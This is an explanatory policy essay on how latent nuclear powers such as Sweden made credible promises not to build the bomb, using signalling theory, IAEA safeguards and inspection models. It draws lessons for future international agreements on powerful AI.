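# How states able to build nuclear weapons made their renunciation credible, and what could carry over to AI

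## What is a latent nuclear power, and what does it give up?

Nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer countries than governments once expected. In 1963 US President John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 states might have the means to make them by the 1970s. Nine states have them today. Carl Robichaud argues in the magazine *Asterisk* that this is mostly because the great majority of governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of a bomb and decided against it.

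Many of those governments could have built nuclear weapons. Analysts call a state a latent nuclear power if it has no nuclear weapons but has the materials, plants and skills to build them fairly soon. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted 31 states that were latent at some time between 1939 and 2012. Only 13 have ever had nuclear weapons, according to *Atomic Ambiguity*, a later study that draws on their count.

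A renunciation is a state's declared and lasting decision not to build or keep a weapon it could have. Sweden, Japan, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa each made one, and each had to convince others it was sincere while much of its nuclear industry kept running. Robichaud looks to this history for lessons about artificial intelligence, because governments may one day want to promise not to build the most powerful systems and would face the same disbelief.

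### What a bomb requires

A usable nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a design that sets off an explosive chain reaction in it, and a means of delivery such as an aircraft or a missile.

Fissile material is the hardest of these to get, and its two main kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, according to the 2025 yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Below 20 per cent, the product counts as low-enriched uranium, which most power reactors use. At 20 per cent and above, it counts as highly enriched. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel as the reactor runs, and a state needs a reprocessing plant to separate it chemically from the spent fuel.

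Designing a weapon takes time too. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) describes an estimate by Robert Harney and colleagues, who listed 196 tasks between uranium concentrate and a first batch of six weapons and calculated that a crash programme would take about five years to complete them. Sagan suspects that some of their figures are too long because they assumed American testing and safety practices. A government content with a simple "gun-type" device, which fires one piece of uranium into another, could skip much of that work. Aircraft and missiles that could deliver a bomb also have ordinary military uses, so a state that owns them isn't necessarily planning to build one.

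Enrichment and reprocessing plants are harder to interpret. In the past, governments that wanted weapons usually tried to build such plants in secret. John Carlson (2022), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, points out that a state can also become latent by building them openly as part of its civilian fuel supply, without revealing any intention. One honest reason to build them is to have fuel in case supplies fail. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that some countries are considering their own plants for this reason.

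Measures of latency that leave out these plants give badly wrong results. Sagan criticized one index that relied on general industrial indicators, such as nitric acid production and car manufacture. The index placed Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later.

### Breakout time and hedging

Breakout time is how long a state would need to build a first nuclear weapon from its present position. Specialists on Iran often use the term more narrowly. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, counts only the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade material for one device at declared plants. Turning that material into a weapon would take more time.

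How far along the material is makes a large difference. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and plants around the world, estimates the time a state would need to turn various materials into finished metal parts for a bomb:

| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
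| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 3–12 months |

These times are short because the IAEA assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs for the conversion and has made and tested all the other parts of the weapon.

Estimates for whole countries are much rougher. In 1977 a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter put Japan, Sweden and South Africa one year from a bomb, because all three had access to fissile material. It put Argentina and Brazil, which had reactors but no separated material, four years away. Sagan, who reports these figures, objects that they were based on American experience and assumed a competent bureaucracy and a government united behind the project. Later estimates for Japan vary. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 1999 that Japan could have a crude device within a year, while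 other analysts have said two years, or less than six months.

Some states deliberately keep their breakout time short. This is called hedging, which means renouncing the weapon for now while keeping the means to build it later. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, identified hedging as a distinct strategy between pursuing a bomb and giving one up. It can bring rewards. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country might start making atomic bombs if it were attacked. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, treats this as one of many attempts to gain influence from a weapon that had not been built. A government that hopes for such influence has a reason to keep its neighbours slightly worried.

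From outside, a hedging state can look just like one that wants only electricity. Analysts have often misjudged which is which, and Levite (2019) argues in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that they have mostly erred by seeing a drive for weapons where governments had other motives. Some states may have had no settled intention. Sagan cites Itty Abraham's observation that leaders can be undecided and that ministries and laboratories within one state can have different aims.

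Outsiders judge a latent nuclear power by its conduct as well as its equipment. In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, Ford (2024), a former US official responsible for non-proliferation, notes that Germany's part in a uranium enrichment consortium troubles almost nobody, while Iran's enrichment troubles a great many governments. Ford attributes the difference partly to Iran having moved much closer to a weapon and partly to how it had behaved in its region.

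### The treaty and the inspectors

States legally renounce nuclear weapons mainly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could join and keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and accepts inspection. In return, the non-nuclear members get cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology and a pledge from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, though the pledge has no deadline.

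The treaty's bargain has a gap because it does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing for peaceful purposes. A member can obey every rule, come within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a weapon, and then withdraw on ninety days' notice. Iran and others read Article IV of the treaty as giving every member a right to enrich uranium. Ford rejects that reading and thinks other governments made latency worse by tolerating it.

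Inspection relies on safeguards, which are the accounting, visits and seals that the IAEA uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of its non-nuclear members, a state must declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Inspectors compare the operator's books with their own counts and measurements, install cameras, and seal containers. At plants that handle material in bulk, they also draw up a material balance to check that what entered the plant equals what left plus what remains. Material in military uses that the agreement permits, such as fuel for submarine reactors, can be exempt from these procedures for as long as that use lasts.

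The IAEA plans its inspections to notice in time if one "significant quantity" of nuclear material goes missing. This is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that a bomb can require less material than the significant quantity, which people often mistake for the minimum, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. A state might therefore divert enough for a weapon while staying under the threshold that inspectors plan around. If the IAEA also halved its figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

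### Correctness and completeness

A larger weakness came to light in Iraq, which belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors visited its declared sites every year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, teams from the IAEA and a UN commission uncovered a large secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War that those visits had almost entirely missed. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of the reforms that followed, reports that some of the work had gone on in buildings next to those inspectors were entering.

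Inspectors had been concentrating on whether declarations were true. If a state declares 100 kg of plutonium and inspectors find 100 kg, the declaration is correct. But if the state has another 20 kg in an undeclared bunker, the declaration is also incomplete, and inspectors can't discover that by weighing the material at the declared site. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from a US government laboratory, former IAEA staff remember working out the phrase "correctness and completeness" in the offices of Hans Blix, then the agency's director general. They had argued over whether "correctness" already implied "completeness". Iraq had forced them to consider completeness, and North Korea and South Africa soon made it urgent, since in both countries inspectors had a stock of material and a history of production to check it against.

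The safeguards agreements themselves gave the IAEA the authority to look for undeclared material, according to a document in the archive of the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, but they gave inspectors few tools for the job. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on much more, including its uranium mines and some of its nuclear waste, and must let inspectors into more places, at short notice if necessary.

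States choose whether to accept the protocol. It was in force in 144 states by the middle of 2025, according to the IAEA. If the agency finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity anywhere in one of these states, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to an EU statement of June 2026, 75 states have that conclusion and 63 are still under evaluation.

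The IAEA acknowledges that even the broader conclusion can offer only credible assurance, since absolute assurance is impossible. Its analysts map the routes by which a state could acquire material for a bomb, but they do not judge whether the state intends to use any of those routes.

### Weapon, intention and ability

The five states started from four different positions:

- Japan began no weapons programme after the Second World War, but it built a large civilian nuclear industry that could support one.
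- Sweden was among the first countries to explore a bomb seriously, and later shelved the work.
- Argentina and Brazil were rivals, both outside the NPT, and neither could be sure what the other's nuclear programme was for.
- South Africa built six bombs and then took them apart.

The states therefore had different things to give up. Only South Africa had weapons, which a government can dismantle and inspectors can examine. A government can also renounce the intention to build weapons in a speech, a law or a treaty, but a later government can reverse that policy. Mohamed ElBaradei, when head of the IAEA, said that if countries with the know-how also had the fissile material, the world was relying mainly on their "continued good intentions", which could change quickly with their sense of security.

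Ability is the hardest of the three to give up. A state can close a plant or ship its plutonium abroad, but its engineers keep their knowledge, and Ford concludes that some latency will always remain. Most of these states did not try very hard to remove it. In 2002, years after dismantling its bombs, South Africa still held between 450 and 600 kg of highly enriched uranium, under IAEA inspection. Japan has kept tonnes of separated plutonium. Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear explosives in a 1991 treaty that left their civilian nuclear industries in place, and Wohlstetter's team still judged Sweden to be a year from a bomb after it had shelved its programme. Most of these states gave up the weapon, or the prospect of one, and the intention to have it, but they kept much of the ability, which is why others continued to doubt them.

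Among the doubters, regional rivals had the most to fear, and they might arm in response. In 1961 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said that his country would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Neighbours can also press for proof. When South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, African states at the IAEA's general conference insisted on assurance that its declaration was complete.

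The great powers had more ways to apply pressure. The United States and the Soviet Union both made their protection conditional on allies not building nuclear weapons, and the United States could also impose sanctions. Suppliers of reactors, fuel and equipment wanted assurance that they were not helping to build a bomb. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters drew up a list of goods that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, so a state whose promise was in doubt could lose its fuel supply.

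Finally, a government had to persuade its own public, officers and scientists that the country would be safe without the bomb. This could make its other tasks harder, because the ability to build a bomb may reassure people at home, or an ally, for the same reason that it alarms a neighbour. Ford hopes that Japan's plutonium gives China's leader, Xi Jinping, some pause, yet Japan has spent decades telling China that the same plutonium is reactor fuel.

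## Why is a promise not to build the bomb hard to believe?

Rivals have two reasons to doubt a government that renounces nuclear weapons. They cannot see what it intends today, and a state that is arming in secret can make the same promise as one that isn't. Political scientists call this an information problem. There is also a commitment problem, because the government has no simple way to bind whoever comes next. Even if rivals knew that every minister was sincere, those ministers could change their minds after a war scare, lose an election or fall in a coup, and their successors would inherit the reactors and the engineers.

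Measures that help show a state isn't secretly building a bomb now often do little to show that it won't build one later, and vice versa. If inspectors find no secret plant, rivals learn something about the present but not much about what the next government will do. A constitutional ban makes it harder for a future government to order a bomb, but a state that already had a hidden workshop could pass the ban and continue its work there.

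### Signals that cost something

Rivals learn very little from a bare promise because a lying state can make one without giving anything up. They learn more from a costly signal, which is an act that an honest state will take more readily than a deceptive one.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways a government can signal its intentions credibly. It ties its hands when it arranges to be worse off if it later breaks its word, for example by committing itself so publicly that voters would punish a retreat. It sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot recover whatever it does next. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s, when the United States needed ways to make its threats to fight for distant interests believable. Martin (2010), in *International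 Institutions*, links tying hands to the problem of creating a commitment and sinking costs to the problem of conveying information.

Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the state bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds the two remaining combinations, installment costs and reducible costs, and illustrates them with threats. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, the construction is a sunk cost. The upkeep, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year for a NATO base, is an installment cost. Fallout shelters are a reducible cost, because a government that has already paid for them would suffer less if it carried out a threat to fight.

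For a promise, a reducible cost has to work the other way round, so that the state gets its money back by keeping its word. A latent nuclear power might use the four types like this:

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The payment depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk cost: it scraps an expensive reprocessing plant | Reducible cost: it pays a foreign supplier in advance for reactor fuel, which arrives only while it stays non-nuclear |
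| It pays later | Installment cost: it puts up with inspectors in its plants every year | Tied hands: it joins the NPT, knowing that a breach could bring sanctions |

Real measures usually combine these types. Scrapping a plant wastes the money spent on it, and a later government would need years to rebuild it. Installment costs also depend on a promise, since a state that admits inspectors this year can turn them away next year. Quek therefore thinks some installment costs need tied hands to support them.

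In December 2017 Quek tested all four types of cost on 1,707 American adults. Each read that a Country X was threatening war over territory, and that the threat had one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when low. The experiment tested threats between imaginary countries, and promises may work differently.

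In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They argue that sunk costs would not work, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from being left alone until it is ready, and so would spend whatever the peaceful state spends. A state with a secret bomb programme might likewise spend the money to appear peaceful, if it valued the bomb more. The problem is probably less severe for nuclear weapons, because a state can still be punished after it builds its first bomb, whereas some governments fear that advanced AI might put its owner beyond punishment.

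Patell and Guest also criticize the assumption that a state's aims stay fixed, which underlies most theories of signalling. Leaders and their ambitions change, so a signal that reveals a government's aims quite accurately can still be out of date a few years later.

A state ought to be easier to believe if it ties its hands, so that breaking its promise would bring a penalty, but the evidence that leaders fear public punishment is mixed. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Quek cites, studied a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that such fear played a crucial part in any of them. Takei, in a survey experiment that Patell and Guest cite, concluded that fear of public punishment can make assurances credible. Voters may also care little if their government breaks a promise to a foreign enemy. For a state able to build the bomb, material penalties such as losing its reactor fuel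 or an ally's protection are probably a stronger constraint.

### Threats and assurances

Some governments do not want others to believe them completely. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) studies states that tried to bargain with their ability to build a bomb. South Korea sought plutonium in the early 1970s to stop the United States from withdrawing its troops. North Korea threatened in the early 1990s to produce plutonium for weapons unless it received help with energy. Such a state has to convince Washington that it will build the bomb if Washington refuses its demand and will not build it if Washington agrees.

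Volpe argues that each step towards the bomb makes a state's threat to build it more believable and its promise not to build it less so. A state with one small research reactor can easily reassure others but frightens nobody, while one with a stock of weapons-grade material can easily frighten others but must do far more before anyone accepts that it will stop. Volpe finds a "sweet spot" in between, around the point where a state becomes able to produce fissile material. This implies that even a state that sincerely wants to renounce the bomb becomes harder to believe with every further advance.

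Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, partly disagrees, arguing that being technically closer to a bomb improves deterrence as long as the state reassures others by keeping its programme restrained. A restrained programme can include some flirtation with the bomb. It becomes unrestrained when leaders have decided to build one, have made the work a high national priority with broad support at home, and do not intend to turn back. Fuhrmann drew on 20 case studies and statistical models. States that had enrichment or reprocessing plants but showed restraint had fewer crises, and their adversaries were less likely to arm with nuclear weapons. Unrestrained states with such plants risked arms races and preventive attack.

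The two agree that a latent nuclear power has to reassure others, but they differ over how much its nearness to a bomb makes this harder. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are evidence for Fuhrmann's view. All three can make fissile material, but Fuhrmann (2026) notes in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* that few if any foreign observers think they have a crash weapons programme under way.

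Restraint, as Fuhrmann defines it, depends on what leaders have decided, which rivals cannot see. A state that everyone already regards as restrained has solved most of the problem of reassuring others. Fuhrmann's findings are good evidence that a state can be close to a bomb and still be trusted, but they are less help to a state that is distrusted.

### What inspectors see

A state would not need to trust its rival's promise if inspections could detect cheating at once. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to such inspections because the access that shows a state is complying can also show an enemy where that state's forces are weak, which buildings to bomb, or whom to recruit for a coup.

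They set out the argument in a model of two states. One of them can try to arm in secret, at a cost *k*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *λ*. The other state watches. It notices a failed attempt with probability *τ*, while a successful one becomes obvious to everybody. In exchange for restraint, the watching state offers better terms on whatever the two are disputing. The other state has no reason to cheat if

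*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *S* is the most the deal can offer a state for complying, and *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for cheating. The number *δ*, which is below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheat should expect to lose, and the right side is what it should expect to gain. Better monitoring raises *τ*, which makes the left side larger and cheating less attractive. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the more skilled a state is in nuclear technology, the more closely others must watch it, because a secret effort would succeed sooner.

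If inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, the two sides in this model could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would respond to cheating no more slowly than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

Inspectors learn more than whether a state is building a bomb. The more access they have, the greater the rival's advantage in a war, until the rival would do better to attack than to keep its side of the bargain. A deal therefore needs enough access to convince the rival, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. If no level of access does both, no deal can work. The rival has a commitment problem too, because the inspected state must believe that the rival will not misuse what inspectors find.

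Coe and Vaynman test this on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted them because it feared exposing weaknesses in its own forces. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each navy could count through its spies. Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s to a similar fear of what the United States would do with the information.

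The conflict between access and security is milder for some activities than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on making it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors know where to go. A state could assemble weapons quickly at any of its military bases and pass the work off as testing conventional explosives, so inspectors checking a ban on assembly would have to see much more of the armed forces. The conflict is also milder in states where the press is free and civilian companies run the plants, because inspectors there will learn few secrets that a rival could use.

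### Which technologies can states inspect?

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* extends the argument to every major kind of modern weapon. It classifies each technology by two properties. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Inspectors have to look closely when distinguishability is low. The second is integration, which is how deeply the technology is embedded in a country's civilian economy and armed forces. If a technology is highly integrated, inspecting it closely exposes many other things.

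| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Few obstacles to control, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | States need intrusive inspection but can tolerate it, as with nuclear technology |
| High integration | States watch from outside or restrict what inspectors see, as with warships and aircraft | A "dead zone" where agreements fail, as with cyber weapons |

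Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, five of which changed enough over time to count twice, making 29 episodes. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported their theory, one moderately supported it and five were neutral. No episode went against the theory, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they both classified the episodes and judged whether each one supported the theory, and because states can fail to reach an agreement for many reasons.

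The technologies that changed category are better evidence. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets still flew from large, well-known launch sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Spy satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 US intelligence estimate in which analysts stressed the growing physical differences between missiles and space rockets.

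Bans on space weapons became harder to verify over time. When the superpowers agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, American officials were confident they could recognize a Soviet satellite that broke the rule. Ten years later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armed forces and businesses were coming to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress that the necessary inspections could reveal information too sensitive to risk.

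Peaceful nuclear work is hard to distinguish from weapons work, but nuclear technology is fairly separate from a country's other military technology. One US official observed in 1967 that intelligence agencies could often locate a nuclear plant but usually couldn't know what went on inside without an inspection. Inspectors learn a lot about the plant but almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft.

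West German officials worried that year that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not raise any wider military danger. They also thought inspections could satisfy Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give it less reason to attack.

### How much can a clean inspection tell a rival?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its neighbour is arming in secret (the numbers here are invented). Of 1,000 such neighbours, 300 would be deceptive and 700 would be honest.

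The neighbour now pledges never to build the bomb. If 95 per cent of the 700 honest states and 90 per cent of the 300 deceptive ones would make this pledge, then 665 honest states and 270 deceptive ones make it. A state that pledges therefore has a 270 in 935 chance of being deceptive, or about 29 per cent. The chance was 30 per cent before the pledge, so the government has learned almost nothing from it.

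Suppose inspectors then visit, catching 80 per cent of deceptive states and wrongly accusing 5 per cent of honest ones. Only 54 of the 270 deceptive states pass, along with about 632 honest ones. A second inspection, equally accurate and fully independent, would catch most of the remaining deceptive states.

| | Deceptive states left | Honest states left | Chance that the neighbour is arming |
|---|---|---|---|
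| At the start | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| After a pledge | 270 | 665 | 29% |
| After one clean inspection | 54 | 632 | 8% |
| After two clean inspections | 11 | 600 | 2% |

Almost every state pledges not to build nuclear weapons, so the pledge does little to show which states will keep it. Inspections are much better evidence because honest states usually pass them and deceptive states usually fail.

The second inspection helps this much only if it can find what the first one missed. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq kept returning to declared sites. Two teams that both did this would overlook the same hidden plant, and the figure would stay at about 8 per cent.

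Inspections can also accuse innocent states. Of the states that fail the first inspection, 216 are cheating and about 33 are innocent, so roughly 13 per cent of the accusations are wrong. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out these false alarms, but a government thinking about bombing a suspect plant has to consider them.

The 2 per cent chance that the neighbour is cheating applies only to the present. Suppose an honest neighbour also has a 3 per cent chance each year of deciding to arm, perhaps because an ally has abandoned it or a general has seized power. Over ten years this compounds to about 26 per cent. Adding the chance that the neighbour was cheating all along brings the total to about 28 per cent, nearly as high as before the pledge. More thorough inspection today would hardly change this, because inspectors cannot find a weapons programme that has not yet begun.

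Inspectors who keep coming back might catch a new programme after it starts, but that may be too late if the neighbour could finish a weapon quickly. The new government's decision to start a programme depends partly on what it expects to lose.

### Four questions for each case

Sweden, Japan, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa relied on very different measures, from speeches to the dismantling of bombs. Four questions help to establish what each measure did:

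- Did it reveal intentions? It did so only if a deceptive state would have been less willing to take the step, or more likely to be caught.
- Did it raise the cost of reneging? A later government might still want the bomb, but it would have more to lose by building one.
- Did it lengthen breakout time? If a state has closed a plant or sent its fissile material abroad, other countries have longer to react to a change of mind.
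- Did it account for the past? A state that once produced fissile material has to show what became of all of it, or others will suspect that it kept some back.

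## What did Sweden abandon, and how did it show this?

In the 1960s Sweden gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, which its scientists had been preparing since August 1945, when the armed forces asked them what they knew about the American bomb. Sweden had never built a weapon, and its parliament had never decided to build one. Much of what it had to renounce was therefore knowledge, along with reactors that it wanted for electricity anyway.

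### A bomb inside a civilian programme

Two organisations shared the work. FOA, the national defence research institute, studied the weapon and its effects. The state and 24 industrial companies jointly owned the other, AB Atomenergi, which was founded in 1947 to develop civilian nuclear power. The historian Jonter dates their formal cooperation to 1949 in *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001). In a companion report on the company, he writes that AB Atomenergi was to work out how to produce weapons-grade plutonium, build a plant to separate it, and find heavy water that the selling country would not insist on inspecting.

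A reactor that uses heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, can run on natural uranium. Sweden had large, low-grade uranium deposits, so with such a reactor it would not need to enrich uranium or buy it abroad. The reactor can also make plutonium for bombs if its operators change the fuel often.

In 1955 FOA calculated that producing three plutonium bombs a year would require an investment of 250 million kronor, plus 30 million a year in running costs. Using uranium-235 would double the running costs. FOA counted it as an advantage that the plutonium plants could serve the power industry if Sweden decided against the bomb. Each weapon would weigh about 100 kg and contain 6 kg of plutonium.

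The most thorough plan came in February 1962 from a group advising the Supreme Commander, the head of the armed forces. The group estimated that 100 tactical weapons for use against an invading force would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, or about 5 per cent of the defence budget over ten years.

Planners considered two power reactors. Ågesta, near Stockholm, could have produced 18–20 kg of plutonium a year if its operators changed the fuel twice as often as usual. The 1962 group preferred Marviken, near Norrköping, which AB Atomenergi built but never put into operation.

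By 1968 Sweden had most of what it needed to build nuclear weapons. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) lists three things that were still missing: a reprocessing plant, a supply of heavy water and a finished delivery system. Two Saab aircraft might have carried the bombs after further development. AB Atomenergi had 202 tonnes of heavy water in 1968, according to *Making a Historical Survey of a State's Nuclear Ambitions* (Jonter, 2003), but a weapons programme needed heavy water free of a supplier's legal conditions.

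Estimates of how close Sweden came to building a bomb vary widely, even with the archives open. In 1965, military planners expected to need five and a half years from a decision to production. The journalist Christer Larsson later claimed that six months would have been enough. Jonter rejects that figure because Sweden lacked the necessary plant and heavy water, but thinks it could probably have made its first device within two years.

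### Protection research

The plans became a public issue in 1954, when the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, called for Swedish nuclear weapons. The governing Social Democrats were divided. Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who at first favoured the bomb, persuaded the party's board in 1956 to postpone the decision. The delay gave supporters time for technical preparations and opponents time to campaign for disarmament.

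In 1958 FOA offered the politicians two research programmes, one to develop a nuclear weapon and the other to study how to protect Sweden against one.

| | Device programme | Protection programme |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prepare a Swedish weapon | Defend Sweden against other countries' weapons |
| Staff | 395 | 283 |
| Cost | About 120 million kronor | About 100 million kronor |
| Plutonium | 10 kg by 1965 | Some, not necessarily weapons-grade |

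In July 1958, Sweden's parliament chose research on protection against nuclear weapons. Under the policy that followed, which politicians called "freedom of action", Sweden would neither build the bomb nor rule it out.

The two programmes were similar in size and overlapped in content. Engineers who design a shelter need to predict what a nuclear explosion does, which requires knowing something about how the bomb works. A Social Democratic committee admitted in 1959 that nobody could draw a clear line between protection and design. FOA complained that the limits were too narrow for it to keep the option open.

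In 1960 the government told FOA not to do research aimed at producing technical and economic information for making or testing nuclear weapons. That spring and summer, AB Atomenergi gave FOA detailed studies of a Swedish plutonium factory, including its costs and staffing. Jonter concludes that FOA overstepped the government's limit at least a couple of times.

FOA had two possible defences. First, the Supreme Commander, who was not bound by the directive, wanted the information and could ask FOA to obtain it. Second, the directive banned certain research, which arguably did not include supplying information for a study. Jonter accepts that both readings are possible but asks what purpose the limit served if FOA could avoid it by working for a different customer or wording the task differently. The government dropped the ban from its instructions starting in the 1962/63 budget year. Jonter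 suspects that ministers wanted wider research but did not want to ask parliament, which would probably have refused.

Foreign inspectors would have struggled to enforce such a limit because it depended on the purpose of the research. A physicist could do the same calculation for a bunker or a bomb and leave much the same notes. The protection programme's rule against weapons-grade plutonium was easier to check, since a laboratory can measure a sample's composition. Inspectors can also check quantities. FOA never had more than about 600 grams of plutonium, a tenth of what it planned to put in one bomb.

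Access to secret information would not have settled what Sweden intended either, because different sources supported opposite conclusions. In 1961 Prime Minister Erlander told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that he now thought nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. A few months later the Supreme Commander's group recommended acquiring them unless the world agreed on a ban.

### How the option lost its supporters

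Swedish public opinion turned against nuclear weapons while the politicians waited. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes supported acquiring them and 36 per cent were opposed. By 1965, 17 per cent were in favour and 69 per cent were opposed. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959. Inga Thorsson, who led the Social Democratic women's federation, organised local meetings against the bomb, and churches and labour unions joined the opposition.

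The armed forces also became less united. The army and navy feared that most of the nuclear money would go to the air force, while the air force worried that the bomb might take money from its new fighter aircraft. Spending five per cent of the defence budget on the bomb looked affordable, but each service compared that sum with the equipment it might lose. By 1965 the Supreme Commander was calling the bomb a political matter and asking only for research funds.

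*Atomic Bombast* (Cole, 1996) puts more weight on the national budget, arguing that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons at the same time.

The United States made it harder for Sweden to build a bomb by offering it a cheaper way to produce electricity. In the late 1950s it lowered the price of enriched uranium, the fuel for light-water reactors. Buyers had to promise not to use it for weapons and to accept American inspections. Weapons-grade plutonium is also harder to obtain from the spent fuel of a light-water reactor than from that of a heavy-water one.

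This upset the plan to make bombs as a by-product of the power programme. Starting Marviken on American fuel would bring in American inspectors. Its operators could switch to Swedish uranium later, but military planners noted that the switch could hardly be concealed and would take time and money. Ågesta had a similar problem, since using its American heavy water for weapons would violate a 1956 agreement. The power industry also didn't need a Swedish reprocessing plant, because it expected to use one in Belgium. By 1965 civilian planners were ignoring military needs, so a bomb would have required its own reactor and factories.

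Swedish scientists wondered whether the United States had set the low price with this in mind. In January 1963 one of them, Jan Rydberg, asked Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg denied any political motive, then asked whether Sweden was planning to build nuclear weapons. Rydberg replied that there was no such programme, but that protection research would be useful if Sweden ever decided to start one. Seaborg said the United States would take an extremely negative view of that. In 2001 Jonter left open whether the low price was a deliberate strategy, but by 2019 he was writing that the United States had lowered it to limit the spread of weapons.

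Sweden also depended on the United States for missiles, which it had permission to buy and manufacture. This gave Washington further leverage.

Swedish officers had another reason to think they could do without the bomb. In 1960 the US National Security Council decided that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden, as part of a NATO or UN response, if the Soviet bloc attacked it alone. Jonter finds no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government about this decision. Swedish commanders nevertheless seem to have concluded that the American nuclear umbrella covered them, which made it easier for them and for the Conservative Party to give up the bomb. In *Sweden Without the Bomb*, Cole (1994) calls this logic "most astonishing", since Sweden was not in NATO.

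Sweden's weapons plans ended in practice in 1966. FOA had asked for 6 million kronor for work that would shorten the time needed to build a weapon. The government approved half the money and required FOA to spend it on other research. Jonter regards this decision as the point when Sweden abandoned its plans, two years before it made any international promise.

### Who believed Sweden, and why?

In 1968 parliament approved a defence bill stating that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. The government signed the NPT on 19 August and ratified it in January 1970. FOA had closed and decontaminated its plutonium laboratory by 1972, and in December of that year it sent its last large delivery of plutonium to AB Atomenergi. Some of its weapons researchers began to advise Swedish disarmament negotiators.

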